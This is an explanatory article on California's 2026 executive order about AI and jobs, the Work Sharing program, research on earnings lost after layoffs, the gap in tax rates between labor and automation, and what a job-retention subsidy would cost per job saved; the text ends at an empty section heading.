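# Subsidies for California companies that keep workers instead of replacing them with AI

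## What the executive order asks California to study

A retention subsidy is money or a tax reduction that a government gives an employer on condition that it keeps existing jobs. Governments have mostly paid such subsidies in recessions or to stop a large employer from moving away. The US federal government paid firms to keep their staff during the Covid-19 pandemic, and states such as Ohio give tax credits for jobs that stay in the state. The idea came up in California in 2026 because technology companies were laying off thousands of people at a time and naming artificial intelligence as a cause.

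The executive order on AI and jobs that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on May 21, 2026 does not tell state agencies to study subsidies for companies that keep workers instead of replacing them with AI. Cecilia Kang reported otherwise in The New York Times, writing in *California’s Governor Signs A.I. Order Aimed at Protecting Workers* (2026) that Newsom had ordered agencies to study "how to subsidize companies that keep employees." None of the fourteen numbered clauses in *Executive Order N-6-26* mentions paying a firm to keep a worker. The word "tax" does not appear in the order, and "subsidized" appears once, in reference to temporary jobs for people who have already lost theirs.

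SiliconANGLE's *California to explore possible subsidies for companies that don’t replace workers* (2026) repeated the claim in its headline. The Decoder's *California governor signs first US executive order to protect workers*, which drew on the Times, listed the subsidies first among the order's "specifics". Reporters and lawyers who read the order itself mostly described it differently. Russell (2026), in the Sacramento Bee story *Gavin Newsom orders California to plan for aid to workers*, described planning for people whom AI had already displaced. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Targets AI Job Displacement in Seeking Agency Proposals* (2026) described protecting and retraining displaced workers. Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026), which the law firm wrote for its employer clients, went through the directives one by one and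 listed no retention subsidy.

The source of Kang's sentence is unclear. It may have come from the governor's own publicity, which is worded more loosely than the order. Clause 11 tells GO-Biz, the state's business development office, to run "educational and other initiatives" for firms taking up AI. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), changes this to "educational and incentive opportunities", in a sentence that ends with workforce training and retention. A reader could easily take that to mean money for keeping staff. The release also lists "universal basic capital", the idea of giving every resident a stake in stocks or funds, a phrase that appears in the Times but not in the order. Another possible source is the term "subsidized employment". The nonprofit newsroom CalMatters used it correctly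 in the body of its story, for a way to help displaced workers, but the summary above the story shortened it to "job subsidies", which could easily be misread as subsidies for employers who keep jobs.

### Keeping a job, or help after losing one

Clause 3(b) comes closest to the reported study. It gives California's Labor and Workforce Development Agency (LWDA) 180 days to send the governor a workplan for raising awareness of, and enrollment in, "employment stability payments through Work Share". Work Share, usually called Work Sharing, is the state's short-time work program, in which a firm cuts hours instead of staff and unemployment insurance replaces part of the lost pay. In a recital that gives the reason for the clause, Newsom names Work Sharing as an example of existing programs that offer alternatives to layoffs and help businesses keep trained employees, and calls these programs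 "currently underutilized".

The order does call for more use of public money to keep people in their jobs, so the Times was partly right. But Work Sharing pays the worker, not the employer. The recital also describes a program for firms that will "recover when business conditions improve", which fits a furniture maker in a recession better than an insurer whose software now handles a third of its claims. Planning how to bring more firms into an existing program is also a smaller task than studying the possible design, coverage and cost of a new subsidy. No clause requires anyone to make such an estimate. The order mentions the Department of Finance, the obvious body to make one, only as one of three agencies that must review academic research on AI and the labor market.

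Clause 3(a) requires LWDA to review the "safety net" for displaced workers, including severance pay and compensation in stock or other equity, and to recommend improvements. The review also covers temporary subsidized employment, with "CalWORKs/JobsNOW" as the example. CalWORKs is the state's cash-aid program for low-income families with children. JobsNOW is a San Francisco program that covers part of the wage when an employer hires someone who is out of work. This kind of subsidy is paid for hiring, so a firm might receive it for taking on a bookkeeper who lost a job to software, but a firm that had kept its bookkeepers would get nothing.

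Severance is harder to classify. Workers receive it after losing their jobs, but having to pay it gives employers a reason to reconsider layoffs, so a severance rule can save some jobs without public money. The law firm Duane Morris told its clients that the review could lead to new guidance or requirements on what employers owe people they let go because of AI. Clause 3(a) also calls for a comparison with other countries' policies, where practicable. LWDA could use this to study Germany or Italy, where short-time pay is a large part of the state's response to threatened layoffs, though the clause does not require it to.

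Clause 11 mentions retention, but only as a side condition. It directs GO-Biz and its small business office to help firms adopt "opportunity AI", a term that the order does not define, as Akin Gump pointed out. They are also to teach small businesses good practice in using the technology "while supporting workforce training and retention", and to involve the Employment Training Panel, a state body that helps employers pay for training. The clause does not make any of this help depend on headcount. The more natural reading is that the state wants small firms to use more AI and hopes that they will train their workers instead of dismissing them, though an official who read the wording generously could base a retention incentive on it.

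Clause 10, on worker ownership, is the only part of the order that mentions economic support for companies. GO-Biz must look at how other states provide "direct and indirect economic support" for starting employee-owned companies or converting existing firms into them. Employee owners may well be slower to cut their own jobs, but the support would be tied to employee ownership, so a firm could receive it and still cut jobs.

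Clause 9 requires the Government Operations Agency to give the governor options to "alter incentive structures" so that companies build and deploy AI for the public good. The options may include voluntary or mandatory programs that direct part of AI companies' revenue to beneficial uses that the market would not fund. The recitals list AI safety, better government services, climate change and basic needs such as clean water and food as purposes, but not employment. The agency may go beyond the clause's examples in its recommendations. Even so, the revenue would pay for deploying AI, which is a different use from paying firms to keep workers instead of replacing them with AI. Clause 9 does suggest a possible source of funds for such a subsidy, since it is the only clause that raises the possibility of a compulsory charge on the industry.

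Two other clauses concern jobs that still exist. LWDA must recommend changes to Cal-WARN, the California law that requires advance notice of mass layoffs, relocations and closures, so that the notices give earlier warning of industry trends. It must also review how unions and employers are bargaining over new technology. According to a recital in the order, union contracts often provide for consultation, consent and compensation when an employer brings in new systems. A consent clause can preserve a job at the employer's expense, while notice by itself only gives the worker and the state some weeks to act.

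| Clause | What the agencies must produce | Due | Which stage it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Review of research on AI and the labor market, with early warning signs | August 19, 2026 | Information |
| 7 | Dashboard of AI's effects, from unemployment insurance data | August 19, 2026 | Information |
| 4 | Review of collective bargaining over new technology | October 15, 2026 | Mostly before a job is lost |
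| 5 | Review of workforce training programs | October 15, 2026 | Mostly after |
| 9 | Options for steering AI toward the public good | October 15, 2026 | Neither |
| 2 | Recommendations on Cal-WARN | November 17, 2026 | Shortly before |
| 3(a) | Review of severance, equity and temporary subsidized employment | November 17, 2026 | After |
| 3(b) | Workplan to raise Work Share enrollment | November 17, 2026 | Keeping the job |
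| 3(c), 3(d) | Service opportunities, and recommendations on training for the unemployed | November 17, 2026 | Mostly after |
| 6 | Summaries of what businesses report about technology and hiring | Twice a year through 2027 | Information |
| 10, 11 | Support for worker ownership and for small firms adopting AI | No date | Indirectly, keeping the job |

### Newsom on the payroll tax

A retention subsidy can also be a tax cut, and Newsom's public remarks on taxes went further than the order. On May 19, two days before the signing, Newsom told a Washington conference of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, that companies were going to make a fortune from AI and that the country could not keep a payroll tax system that "taxes jobs and then subsidizes automation". Newsom argued, The New York Times reported, that tax breaks for companies that automate and displace employees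 enrich the companies but hurt workers doubly, since workers still pay tax on their wages. If that is right, a government could favor workers instead by cutting the tax on employing people, taxing machines more, or giving a credit to firms that keep their staff.

Newsom did not choose among these in the reported remarks, and the occasion was national. White (2026), in *'The whole system has to be reimagined'*, described him as testing a populist message on Democratic professionals before a likely run for president. Russell, in *Newsom says AI resentment to dominate future elections. 'The pitchforks are here'*, reported that Newsom also blamed "broken" tax codes and outdated inheritance rules for the wealth gap. The largest U.S. payroll taxes, for Social Security and Medicare, are federal, so no governor can change them.

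The governor's office told the Times that the order does not specifically mention an overhaul of tax policy, but that agencies could consider one as they develop new labor policies for AI. This is the best evidence on record that a tax credit for keeping workers was at least among the possibilities Newsom's staff had in mind. However, it was only a remark to a newspaper, and it did not assign anyone to study the idea.

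A month later Newsom sounded less inclined to act through state taxes. Fortune (2026) reported on an essay in which he argued that billionaires can move to Texas or Florida, that wealth "shops for the state with the lowest taxes", and that the fight therefore belongs at the federal level. Newsom was writing about taxes on wealth, but employers can also move, so the same reasoning would count against a state tax on automation. It would count much less against a credit, which gives employers little reason to leave.

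### What the agencies have delivered

This kind of executive order directs officials, not employers. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Aims to Soften AI’s Impact on Workers* told companies that nothing changes for them now, and Akin Gump added that the order lacks the force of law. The Legislature would have to pass a statute to create a new tax credit or spend new money on a subsidy. The order can produce the groundwork for such a statute, and most of that work was due by the middle of November. Duane Morris listed August 19, 2026, as the end of the 90-day period, October 15 as the date for the collective bargaining review, and November 17 as the date for the safety-net review, which falls under the 180-day limit.

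The first product came early, in July, when the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs unemployment insurance, launched the AI-Unemployment Tracker. This is the dashboard that clause 7 calls for, and it follows unemployment claims from occupations exposed to AI. According to EDD's July 24 post, *Introducing The Nation’s First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026), the state built it with the California Policy Lab, a research center at the University of California, and the lab's data and report are also open to the public.

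As of December 6, 2026, the tracker is the only one of the order's main deliverables known to be public. The safety-net review and the Work Share workplan were due almost three weeks earlier, but no published copy of either has been found. LWDA may still have met the deadline, because both documents go "to the Governor" and the order does not require anyone to publish them.

The state has publicly done some related work, nearly all on training. The Employment Development Department's *California Invests in the Future by Preparing Workers and Employers* announces a grant of nearly $750,000 to the California Workforce Association for an AI strategy covering the 45 local boards that run job training and employment services. The strategy overlaps with the "AI playbook" that clause 5 orders for the same boards, although the announcement does not use that name. LWDA also started a pilot called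 AI-Ready California, which awards small credentials in using AI.

The Employment Development Department (EDD) described job-search help, retraining and guidance on health coverage in its July post. A later statement, *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, lists the tracker, the grant and the pilot as the state's response since May. Neither mentions Work Sharing, even though EDD runs it and it is the one program the order singles out as an underused alternative to layoffs. A workplan may have been under way without being announced, but the public effort has gone to measuring job loss and preparing people for other work.

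Clause 14 also tells agencies to take account of Engaged California, the state's online program for public deliberation. According to the program's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), residents could answer a questionnaire from May 7 to July 2, small group discussions followed, and a report was due later in the year.

### The unions' answer, and a new governor

California's unions saw the order as a concession and asked for more. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, told CalMatters that it was good to see Newsom acknowledge the harm AI could do to workers but "not enough to just study the issue". Gonzalez added that catastrophic job loss was a political choice. The unions had leverage because labor leaders in California and in states with early presidential primaries had pledged in February to withhold support from a Newsom campaign in 2028 unless the governor acted to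 protect workers from AI. The state senator for the 28th district was warmer about the order. In a press release on the California State Senate website, the senator welcomed its deadlines but also asked for retraining that leads to real jobs and for a genuine voice for labor when employers bring in AI.

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, objected from the other side, telling SiliconANGLE that policy should help people work with AI agents on more valuable tasks instead of just trying to protect existing jobs. This is a serious argument against retention subsidies in general, because a subsidy tied to today's jobs can keep people in work that is becoming less useful.

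The unions wanted regulation first, and by the end of September they had much of it. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that labor had pushed and vetoed two, both about health care workers. Newsom's office presented the new worker protections as building on the May order in its announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). One stops employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire someone. Another, SB 951, makes them disclose when AI is the cause of a mass layoff. None of the worker protections in the announcement pays companies to keep workers. In a statement, Gonzalez said the four bills that the federation singled out were a beginning, and called for further regulation but not a subsidy.

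September 30 was also the last day for Newsom to act on bills from the final scheduled legislative session of his term. Any law that creates a retention subsidy will therefore almost certainly need the signature of Xavier Becerra, the Democrat who won the November 3 election and takes office in January 2027. If LWDA met its deadline, Newsom received the safety-net review and the Work Share workplan about seven weeks before the end of his term.

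Xavier Becerra has not stated a position on paying employers to keep workers. His campaign's AI platform, *Artificial Intelligence*, promises that if AI changes the economy as fast as many predict, government will adjust "tax, spending, and regulatory priorities" and do whatever it takes to "keep people employed". That promise is broad enough to cover a retention subsidy, and unlike most of Newsom's order, it puts keeping jobs ahead of cushioning their loss. The platform's specific proposals are more familiar: tracking AI's effects on wages and employment, training, and support for people who change roles. It would turn to "broader policy intervention" only if the data showed it was needed.

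The campaign added little detail. CBS News described a race about the cost of living, housing, energy and relations with Washington. Kuang (2026), in *It’s official*, noted that Becerra had avoided sweeping promises and judged that he was unlikely to break sharply with Newsom's policies. On this question, continuity would mean more tracking and training. Work Sharing is the only program in the order that already spends public money to keep people in their jobs.

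## Why pay firms to keep workers, and what a saved job costs

An employer deciding whether to replace a worker with software compares the cost of each. That comparison leaves out the worker's lower pay in later jobs and the money the government will lose in taxes or spend on benefits. Economists call these external costs because they fall on people who have no part in the decision. If these costs are large, firms will cut some jobs that were worth keeping once everyone's losses are counted. A retention subsidy is one way to change the employer's choice.

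### What a layoff costs people outside the firm

Most people who lose a long-held job in a mass layoff find another one, but it tends to pay less, and the difference can last for decades. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, followed Pennsylvania workers who had at least six years with their employer and left between 1980 and 1986, while the firm was shrinking by 30 percent or more. Five years after leaving, their annual losses still equaled about 25 percent of their old earnings.

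The three economists measured the loss by comparing laid-off workers with those who stayed with one employer throughout. People who left at the end of 1981, for example, earned $2,804 a year less than the stayers in the late 1970s (in 1987 dollars). By 1986 the gap was $8,008, so the layoff cost them about $5,200 a year. Their own pay fell by only $2,108. The rest of the loss was raises that the stayers received and they did not, which a comparison of their pay before and after the layoff would have missed.

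Even workers who found a new job in the same industry lost a lot, which suggests that much of their old pay depended on the particular firm. They may have had skills that few other employers needed, or wages above the market rate. The estimate covers only senior workers, who made up about 18 percent of displaced workers nationally, and people with less time in the job probably lost less. But it also leaves out the quarter of displaced workers who never again had wages in Pennsylvania's records. Including them would have made the loss about 15 percentage points larger.

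Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, found much the same nationally, using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They studied men aged 50 or under who lost a job in a mass layoff after at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. Over 20 years, with later losses discounted at 5 percent a year, these men lost an average of 1.7 years of their former pay. Women lost 1.5 years. The men's losses were about one year's pay if unemployment was below 5 percent when they lost the job, and 2.8 years' pay if it was 8 percent or more.

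Some of the damage goes beyond pay. Davis and von Wachter cite research on Pennsylvania men who lost stable jobs in the early 1980s, whose death rates rose by as much as 100 percent in the first years afterward. They call this a very bad case because the recession there was so deep, but studies in Sweden and Norway also found higher mortality after job loss. Other research found that the children of laid-off parents did worse at school.

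None of this evidence comes from layoffs caused by AI. The losses appear in every major industry, so office workers probably face them too. They also tend to be larger for people who have spent longer in an occupation. If AI reduces demand for a whole occupation, a claims examiner may have a harder time than a machinist whose skills were still useful at another factory.

Governments also lose money when people lose work. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) cites an estimate that each person who went out of work between 2010 and 2016 cost public budgets about $4,900 a year, or $6,300 for the long-term jobless. Employers repay part of the cost of unemployment benefits through experience rating, which ties a firm's unemployment insurance tax to the benefits its own workers have drawn, but they repay nothing comparable for disability benefits. *Taxing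 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that an employer that replaces staff with AI also pays less payroll tax, which funds retirement and health programs that may come under more strain as people lose work.

Layoffs may also hurt other firms, because workers are customers. In the mathematical model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that automates a task keeps all the savings in wages, while most of the lost spending falls on its rivals. Each firm therefore gains by automating, regardless of what the others do, and all of them can end up worse off than if they had held back. The paper proposes a tax on each automated task, equal to the lost demand that the firm does not bear. A subsidy of the same size for each job kept would change the firm's incentive by the same amount, but the state would pay out money instead of collecting it. The model is deliberately simple, and in its basic version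 business owners spend nothing on the industry's products. It also provides less support for action by a single state, since many of a California company's customers and rivals are elsewhere.

### Taxes on workers and taxes on machines

A serious economic argument supports Newsom's complaint that the country "taxes jobs and then subsidizes automation." Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo tried to measure how differently workers and machines are taxed by calculating an effective tax rate for each, which is the share of the value they produce that goes to the government rather than to the worker or the investor.

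For labor, they compared what an employer spends on a worker with what the worker gets. The payroll tax takes 15.3 percent of the salary, and income tax takes about another 10 percent from a typical earner. Benefits such as health insurance are untaxed, but research suggests that workers value a dollar of them at only about 65 cents, so the economists treated the other 35 cents as if it were a tax. As a formula:

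effective tax on labor = (payroll and income tax on salary + 35% of benefits) ÷ (salary + benefits)

The answer was about 25.5 percent. It rose to 33.5 percent when they also counted the public benefits that people give up by working.

The tax on machines is harder to work out, because a firm buys a machine in a single year and pays tax on the income over many. The tax depends mostly on how fast the firm can deduct the purchase price. Suppose a company facing the 21 percent federal corporate tax buys servers for $100,000. If it can deduct the full price at once (full expensing), its tax bill falls by $21,000 and the servers cost it $79,000 after tax. The government later takes 21 percent of what the servers earn. The company has then paid 79 percent of the cost and keeps 79 percent of the income, so its rate of return is the same as with no corporate tax. If it must spread the deduction over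 several years, it waits for part of the $21,000, and the tax lowers its return. A company that borrows to buy the servers can also deduct the interest, which can push the tax on the investment below zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues made this calculation for different kinds of business and financing, and included the taxes that investors pay on dividends, interest and capital gains. The effective tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. Faster deductions accounted for about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

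They argue that such a gap does most harm where a worker and a machine cost nearly the same. Automating these tasks, which they call "so-so automation", adds little to production, but the worker still loses the job. In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital, and moving to those rates would raise employment by 4 percent. This tax argument partly depends on the evidence on layoffs. They favor lower taxes on labor in part because they assume workers lose 15 percent of their earnings when they lose a job, a figure from the same line of research as the Pennsylvania study.

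The 2025 federal tax law, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made full expensing permanent. The deduction had been shrinking since 2023 and would have ended in 2027. The table shows corporations' effective tax rates before and after the change, from the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025).

| Corporate investment | Under the earlier rules for 2025 | Under the 2025 law |
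|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Prepackaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, uses a different method from Acemoglu and colleagues, so their figures do not match exactly. But the payroll tax rate is still 15.3 percent, and a gap of more than 20 percentage points between labor and software is a fair summary. *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) puts the rate on software at 7.8 percent when shareholders provide the money and minus 23.3 percent when the company borrows it, so the government literally "subsidizes" automation, in Newsom's word, only when the company borrows. The same tables put the rate on what a firm spends on its workers' skills at 1.8 percent, equal to the overall rate on software, so although federal law favors machines over wages, it does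 not favor them over training.

California's tax deductions for equipment are less generous than the federal ones. According to the California Franchise Tax Board's *2025 Instructions for Form 100 Corporation Tax Booklet*, the state in general does not follow the 2025 federal law. EY (2025), the accounting firm, noted that SB 711, a 2025 state law that brought California's tax code closer to the federal one, still left out the faster federal deductions. A business in California can immediately deduct up to $25,000 of the cost of some equipment, but that limit falls by a dollar for every dollar of purchases above $200,000 and reaches zero at $225,000. The board's *2025 Instructions for Form FTB 3885A Depreciation and Amortization Adjustments* lists these limits for businesses that are not corporations, and the 2023 form for corporations has the same ones.

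Most of the tax advantage for machines is federal, so a state subsidy could offset it but not remove it. California's slower depreciation deductions do little to discourage firms from using AI, because a company that pays a monthly fee for an AI system normally deducts the fee in the year it pays it, just as it deducts wages. Depreciation rules matter more to the companies that own the data centers. For a company renting AI, the remaining tax difference between AI and workers is the tax on wages.

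Other economists doubt that the gap does as much harm as Acemoglu and colleagues say. Eric Zwick, who commented on the paper at the Brookings Institution, agreed that taxes on capital had fallen. But the model's best tax rates depend on how strongly saving and investment respond to taxes. Zwick pointed to estimates of that response around ten times the paper's or more, which would call for a lower tax on capital. He also cited evidence that firms paid more in total wages when faster deductions led them to buy more equipment, and that local employment stayed the same or rose. One study found more skilled jobs and fewer unskilled ones. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, criticized an MIT report that made a similar case, disputing its comparison of tax rates and warning that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth.

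The evidence on equipment may not apply well to software that can do most of a clerk's job. Even so, the earnings losses are a stronger reason for a retention subsidy than the tax gap, because they are better measured and do not depend on what the right tax on capital is.

### The case against, and the argument for a time limit

US employers laid off about 7 percent of their workers every quarter between 1990 and 2011, or around 9 million people a quarter at 2011 employment. Davis and von Wachter think that many of these job losses, perhaps most, caused little hardship, and that the high numbers reflect workers and capital moving to more productive uses. A subsidy that keeps a bookkeeper in a job that software does well also keeps that bookkeeper from working for another employer. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, made the same point in reply to Acemoglu and colleagues, arguing that anyone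 judging the effects of self-checkout machines has to count what the cashiers go on to do.

Automation can also protect jobs. Lawrence Katz, another economist who commented on the paper, cited French research in which automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition, including for less-skilled workers. A firm that accepts a subsidy to delay automating could lose customers to a competitor that automates sooner, and the subsidized jobs would then be lost anyway.

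Delaying a layoff can hurt the worker it is meant to help. In Davis and von Wachter's figures, men in their thirties lost 1.2 years of pay after a mass layoff, while men in their forties lost 1.8 years, even though the calculation for the older men covered a shorter period. Someone who spends five subsidized years in a shrinking occupation and learns nothing new may therefore end up worse off than someone laid off at the start.

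The usual reply is that the aid should be temporary. Workers lose much less from a layoff when jobs are plentiful, so a subsidy that keeps people employed through a bad year can prevent real losses even if their jobs end later. It can also give a firm time to shrink without layoffs. If a tenth of the staff quit or retire each year, a firm of 1,000 could shrink to 900 in a year by not replacing them. *The AI Layoff Trap* applies similar reasoning to its tax, which could pay for retraining and then fall as more workers recover their old incomes.

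This reply is more convincing for a recession than for AI, because recessions end, while demand for a job that software can do may never come back. The occupation could easily be worse off the next year. A time-limited subsidy makes most sense when the worker uses the time to train or look for other work, since otherwise the state is mainly paying to delay the job loss.

### What each saved job costs

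Even a subsidy with a good purpose can waste most of its money on jobs that were never in danger. In a hypothetical example, a firm with 1,000 workers plans to cut 100 over the next year because software can do their work. The state offers $10,000 a year for each worker the firm keeps, about the payroll tax on a $65,000 salary.

For 60 of the 100 jobs, replacing the worker would save the firm more than $10,000 a year, so it cuts them despite the subsidy. For the other 40, it would save less, so the firm takes the subsidy and keeps 940 people instead of 900. These 40 count as jobs saved because the firm would have cut them without the subsidy.

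If the state pays for all 940 workers, it spends $9.4 million to save 40 jobs, or $235,000 per job saved. The firm would have kept the other 900 workers without the subsidy, so $9 million is a windfall.

The state can avoid this by setting a baseline headcount and paying only for workers above it. With a baseline of 900, it pays for the 40 extra workers, which costs $400,000, or $10,000 per job saved. The firm has just as much reason to keep them, because each worker above 900 still brings in $10,000. If the state mistakenly sets the baseline at 850, it pays for 90 workers to save the same 40 jobs, or $22,500 per job saved.

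Setting the baseline too high can instead give a firm too little reason to keep workers. With a baseline of 950, a firm that keeps 940 workers gets nothing. To collect its first $10,000, it would have to keep 951, which is 51 more than it planned. Keeping all 1,000 would bring in $500,000, or only $5,000 for each of the 100 jobs it meant to cut. The firm may well ignore the offer and go down to 900, in which case no subsidy is paid and no jobs are saved.

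| Baseline | Workers the state pays for | Total cost | Cost per job saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 940 | $9.4 million | $235,000 |
| 850 | 90 | $900,000 | $22,500 |
| 900 | 40 | $400,000 | $10,000 |
| 950 | 0 | $0 | The incentive may fail and save no jobs |

The calculation behind the table is:

cost per job saved = subsidy per worker × (workers kept − baseline) ÷ (workers kept − workers the firm would have kept anyway)

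Whether the subsidy is worth having depends on these differences. For a worker on $60,000, the average loss that Davis and von Wachter found comes to about $100,000. Spending $10,000 to prevent that loss is a bargain if one year of subsidy prevents it rather than delaying it. If the state would have to spend $235,000, it could instead give the worker the whole $100,000 and have more than half the money left. A windfall costs the state budget but isn't a loss to society, because the firm's owners still have the money.

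A program that sets one baseline for many firms also pays for jobs that were never at risk. Suppose the state sets the baseline at 90 percent of last year's staff for ten firms of 1,000 workers each. The baseline is exactly right for one of them, the firm in the example. The other nine never meant to cut anyone, so each keeps 1,000 workers and collects $1 million for the 100 above its baseline. The program spends $9.4 million and saves 40 jobs, so the cost is back to $235,000 per job.

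The state would do better if it could give each firm its own baseline, but it would have to ask firms how many jobs they planned to cut, and they have good reason to exaggerate. The firm in the example would collect another $500,000 by claiming that it planned to go down to 850 workers instead of 900. Katz considered a related idea, taxing a company's capital at a rate that depends on whether it keeps its employment stable after investing. Katz worried that such a rule could have unintended effects because so many hard-to-measure factors affect employment, and thought subsidizing the employment of the workers most at risk might be more practical.

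The state can use payroll records to see how many people a firm employed last year, but only the firm knows how many it would employ next year without the subsidy. Depending on that number, the state could pay $10,000 or $235,000 for the same job.

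## California's Work Sharing program

Work Sharing, in which a firm cuts hours instead of staff, avoids part of this problem because it pays only for hours that people have stopped working. California introduced the program in 1978, before any other state, according to EDD's *Miscellaneous MI 90*, a page of guidance on benefit claims. Proposition 13 had just limited the state's tax revenue, and many people expected mass layoffs of public employees. Those layoffs never came, but private employers began to use the program, according to *Short-Time Compensation in the U.S. and California from 2000 to 2022* (Rodriguez, Segal and Von Wachter, 2022). By late 2022, 27 states had a similar program, usually called short-time compensation.

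### How a plan works

Almost any registered business with a California payroll account can apply, as can public bodies such as cities and school districts. Under EDD's *Guide for Work Sharing Employers* (2026), a plan must cover at least two employees and at least 10 percent of the workforce, or of one unit within it. Each participant's hours and wages must both fall by 10 to 60 percent. The employer chooses who takes part in which weeks and can rotate the short weeks among employees. Only permanent staff qualify, whether full-time or part-time. The rules exclude temporary, seasonal and leased workers, as well as corporate officers and major shareholders.

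If a union represents the affected workers, it must sign the application, which gives it a veto. The employer must keep health and retirement benefits as they were, unless it is also cutting them for everyone else, and must estimate how many people it would otherwise have laid off. The California Legislature's *AB1731*, a 2020 act meant to speed up the program, gives EDD ten working days to decide. A plan lasts up to a year, and EDD can approve another as soon as it ends, with no limit on renewals.

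People on Work Sharing do not have to look for another job, as people on ordinary unemployment benefits do, but they must accept any work their employer offers during their time off. Each week the employer certifies how many hours each of them worked and what they earned. The first week is unpaid, as it is for ordinary claims. After that, EDD uses this formula:

weekly payment = weekly unemployment benefit × percentage cut in hours

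If hours and wages fall by different percentages, EDD uses the smaller one.

The full weekly benefit is half of a worker's weekly pay in their best recent quarter, up to $450. That maximum still applied in June 2026, according to the state website's *Employment Development Department (EDD)* page. Anyone who earns more than $900 a week, or about $47,000 a year, therefore reaches the cap.

Suppose an analyst earning $2,500 a week, or $130,000 a year, goes from five days to four. The analyst loses $500 in wages and receives 20 percent of $450, which is $90. That brings weekly income to $2,090. The table compares this with two lower-paid workers.

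| Normal weekly pay | Wages lost when hours fall 20% | Work Sharing payment | Share of the loss replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $100 | $50 | 50% |
| $1,000 | $200 | $90 | 45% |
| $2,500 | $500 | $90 | 18% |

For the well-paid office workers whom many people expect AI to affect most, the program replaces only a small part of the pay they lose when their hours are cut. They may still prefer a pay cut to layoffs of a fifth of their colleagues, but the state's money does little to make the cut easier to accept.

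The low cap is a policy choice. EDD also runs California's disability insurance, which paid up to $1,681 a week in 2025, according to EDD's *Quick Statistics*. If Work Sharing had the same maximum, the analyst could get up to $336 for the missing day. Workers fund disability insurance by paying 1.2 percent of their entire wages, while employers fund Work Sharing through an unemployment insurance tax on only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay.

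In October 2026 the pro-labor think tank Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* called for higher and longer unemployment benefits for people who have lost their jobs, as part of a federal response to AI. A higher maximum benefit would also help people who keep their jobs on shorter hours, because Work Sharing pays a percentage of the ordinary benefit.

### What it costs the employer

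Under experience rating, EDD charges Work Sharing benefits to the employer's reserve account, as it does for a layoff. A lower balance can mean a higher unemployment insurance tax rate in later years. Some employers, including many public bodies, reimburse EDD for the full cost of benefits instead of paying the tax.

In *Work Sharing Program* (2023), a toolkit for promoting the program, EDD tells employers that Work Sharing affects their taxes less than a full layoff would. But its own example suggests that the weekly charge is about the same. A firm with 25 workers needs 200 fewer hours a week, so it can either lay off five people or give all 25 a four-day week. If everyone qualifies for the $450 maximum, the five laid-off workers draw a total of $2,250 a week. On Work Sharing, all 25 workers draw $90 each, which is also $2,250.

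The total depends on how long the payments last. Someone who loses a job may find another within a month or may draw benefits for the full 26 weeks, while a Work Sharing plan can run all year. The firm must also keep providing health insurance for 25 people to get the work of 20. It can recover these costs if business picks up, because it will not have to recruit and train five new people.

In the same example, a year of Work Sharing for 25 people costs about $115,000 in benefits after the unpaid first week. If the firm would otherwise have laid off five of them, that is about $23,000 per job saved. Benefits for five laid-off workers could have cost up to $58,500, which would reduce the extra cost to about $11,000 per job. If the firm would have laid off just two people, the cost is about $57,000 per job saved, before subtracting the benefits those two could have received.

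EDD has to rely on the employer's estimate of the layoffs it avoided, so it cannot tell these two cases apart. Still, a firm gains less by exaggerating than it would under a cash subsidy, because the money goes to the workers, their hours have to fall, and the firm may pay higher taxes later. The main windfall is benefits for reduced hours that the firm would have introduced anyway.

### How many people use it

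Participation rises in recessions but has never been large. Rodriguez and colleagues compared new Work Sharing claims with all new unemployment claims in California, using the monthly reports that states send to the US Department of Labor.

| Downturn | New Work Sharing claims in the busiest month | Highest monthly share of all new claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 recession | 5,095 | 3.5% |
| Great Recession | 16,099 | 7.0% |
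| Pandemic | 9,730 | 1.9% |

The shares are smaller when averaged over longer periods, at 2.9 percent for 2008 and 2009 and 0.8 percent for 2020 to 2022. In *Testimony on Behalf of Work Sharing Bill AB 1731*, the economist Till von Wachter (2020) gave legislators a higher figure, 6 percent, for one of the worst years of the Great Recession, and he too put the pandemic share below 1 percent.

CalMatters (2020) obtained more detailed figures from EDD for the first seven months of the pandemic. EDD approved 8,056 of the 8,924 employers that applied. More than 43,640 workers applied for benefits, or about five for each approved employer. The program paid out $59 million, or about one dollar in every 1,800 of the $106 billion in total unemployment claims.

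Recent figures are harder to find. EDD's *Work Sharing Awareness Increases* (2023) reports that employer applications had risen 31 percent in a year, but does not give the number of applications. EDD's main statistics page lists 163,611 new unemployment claims and $512 million in benefits for September 2025, without separate figures for Work Sharing.

Most participants work for small or medium-sized employers, many of them manufacturers. Manufacturing has averaged 59 percent of claims since 2000, although its share fell to just over a third in the pandemic. About a tenth of the workers who joined in spring 2020 worked for professional, scientific and technical firms, so the program does reach some offices. But the average participant that spring had been earning about $16,000 a quarter, or $1,230 a week, which is half the pay of the analyst in the example.

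### Why so few employers apply

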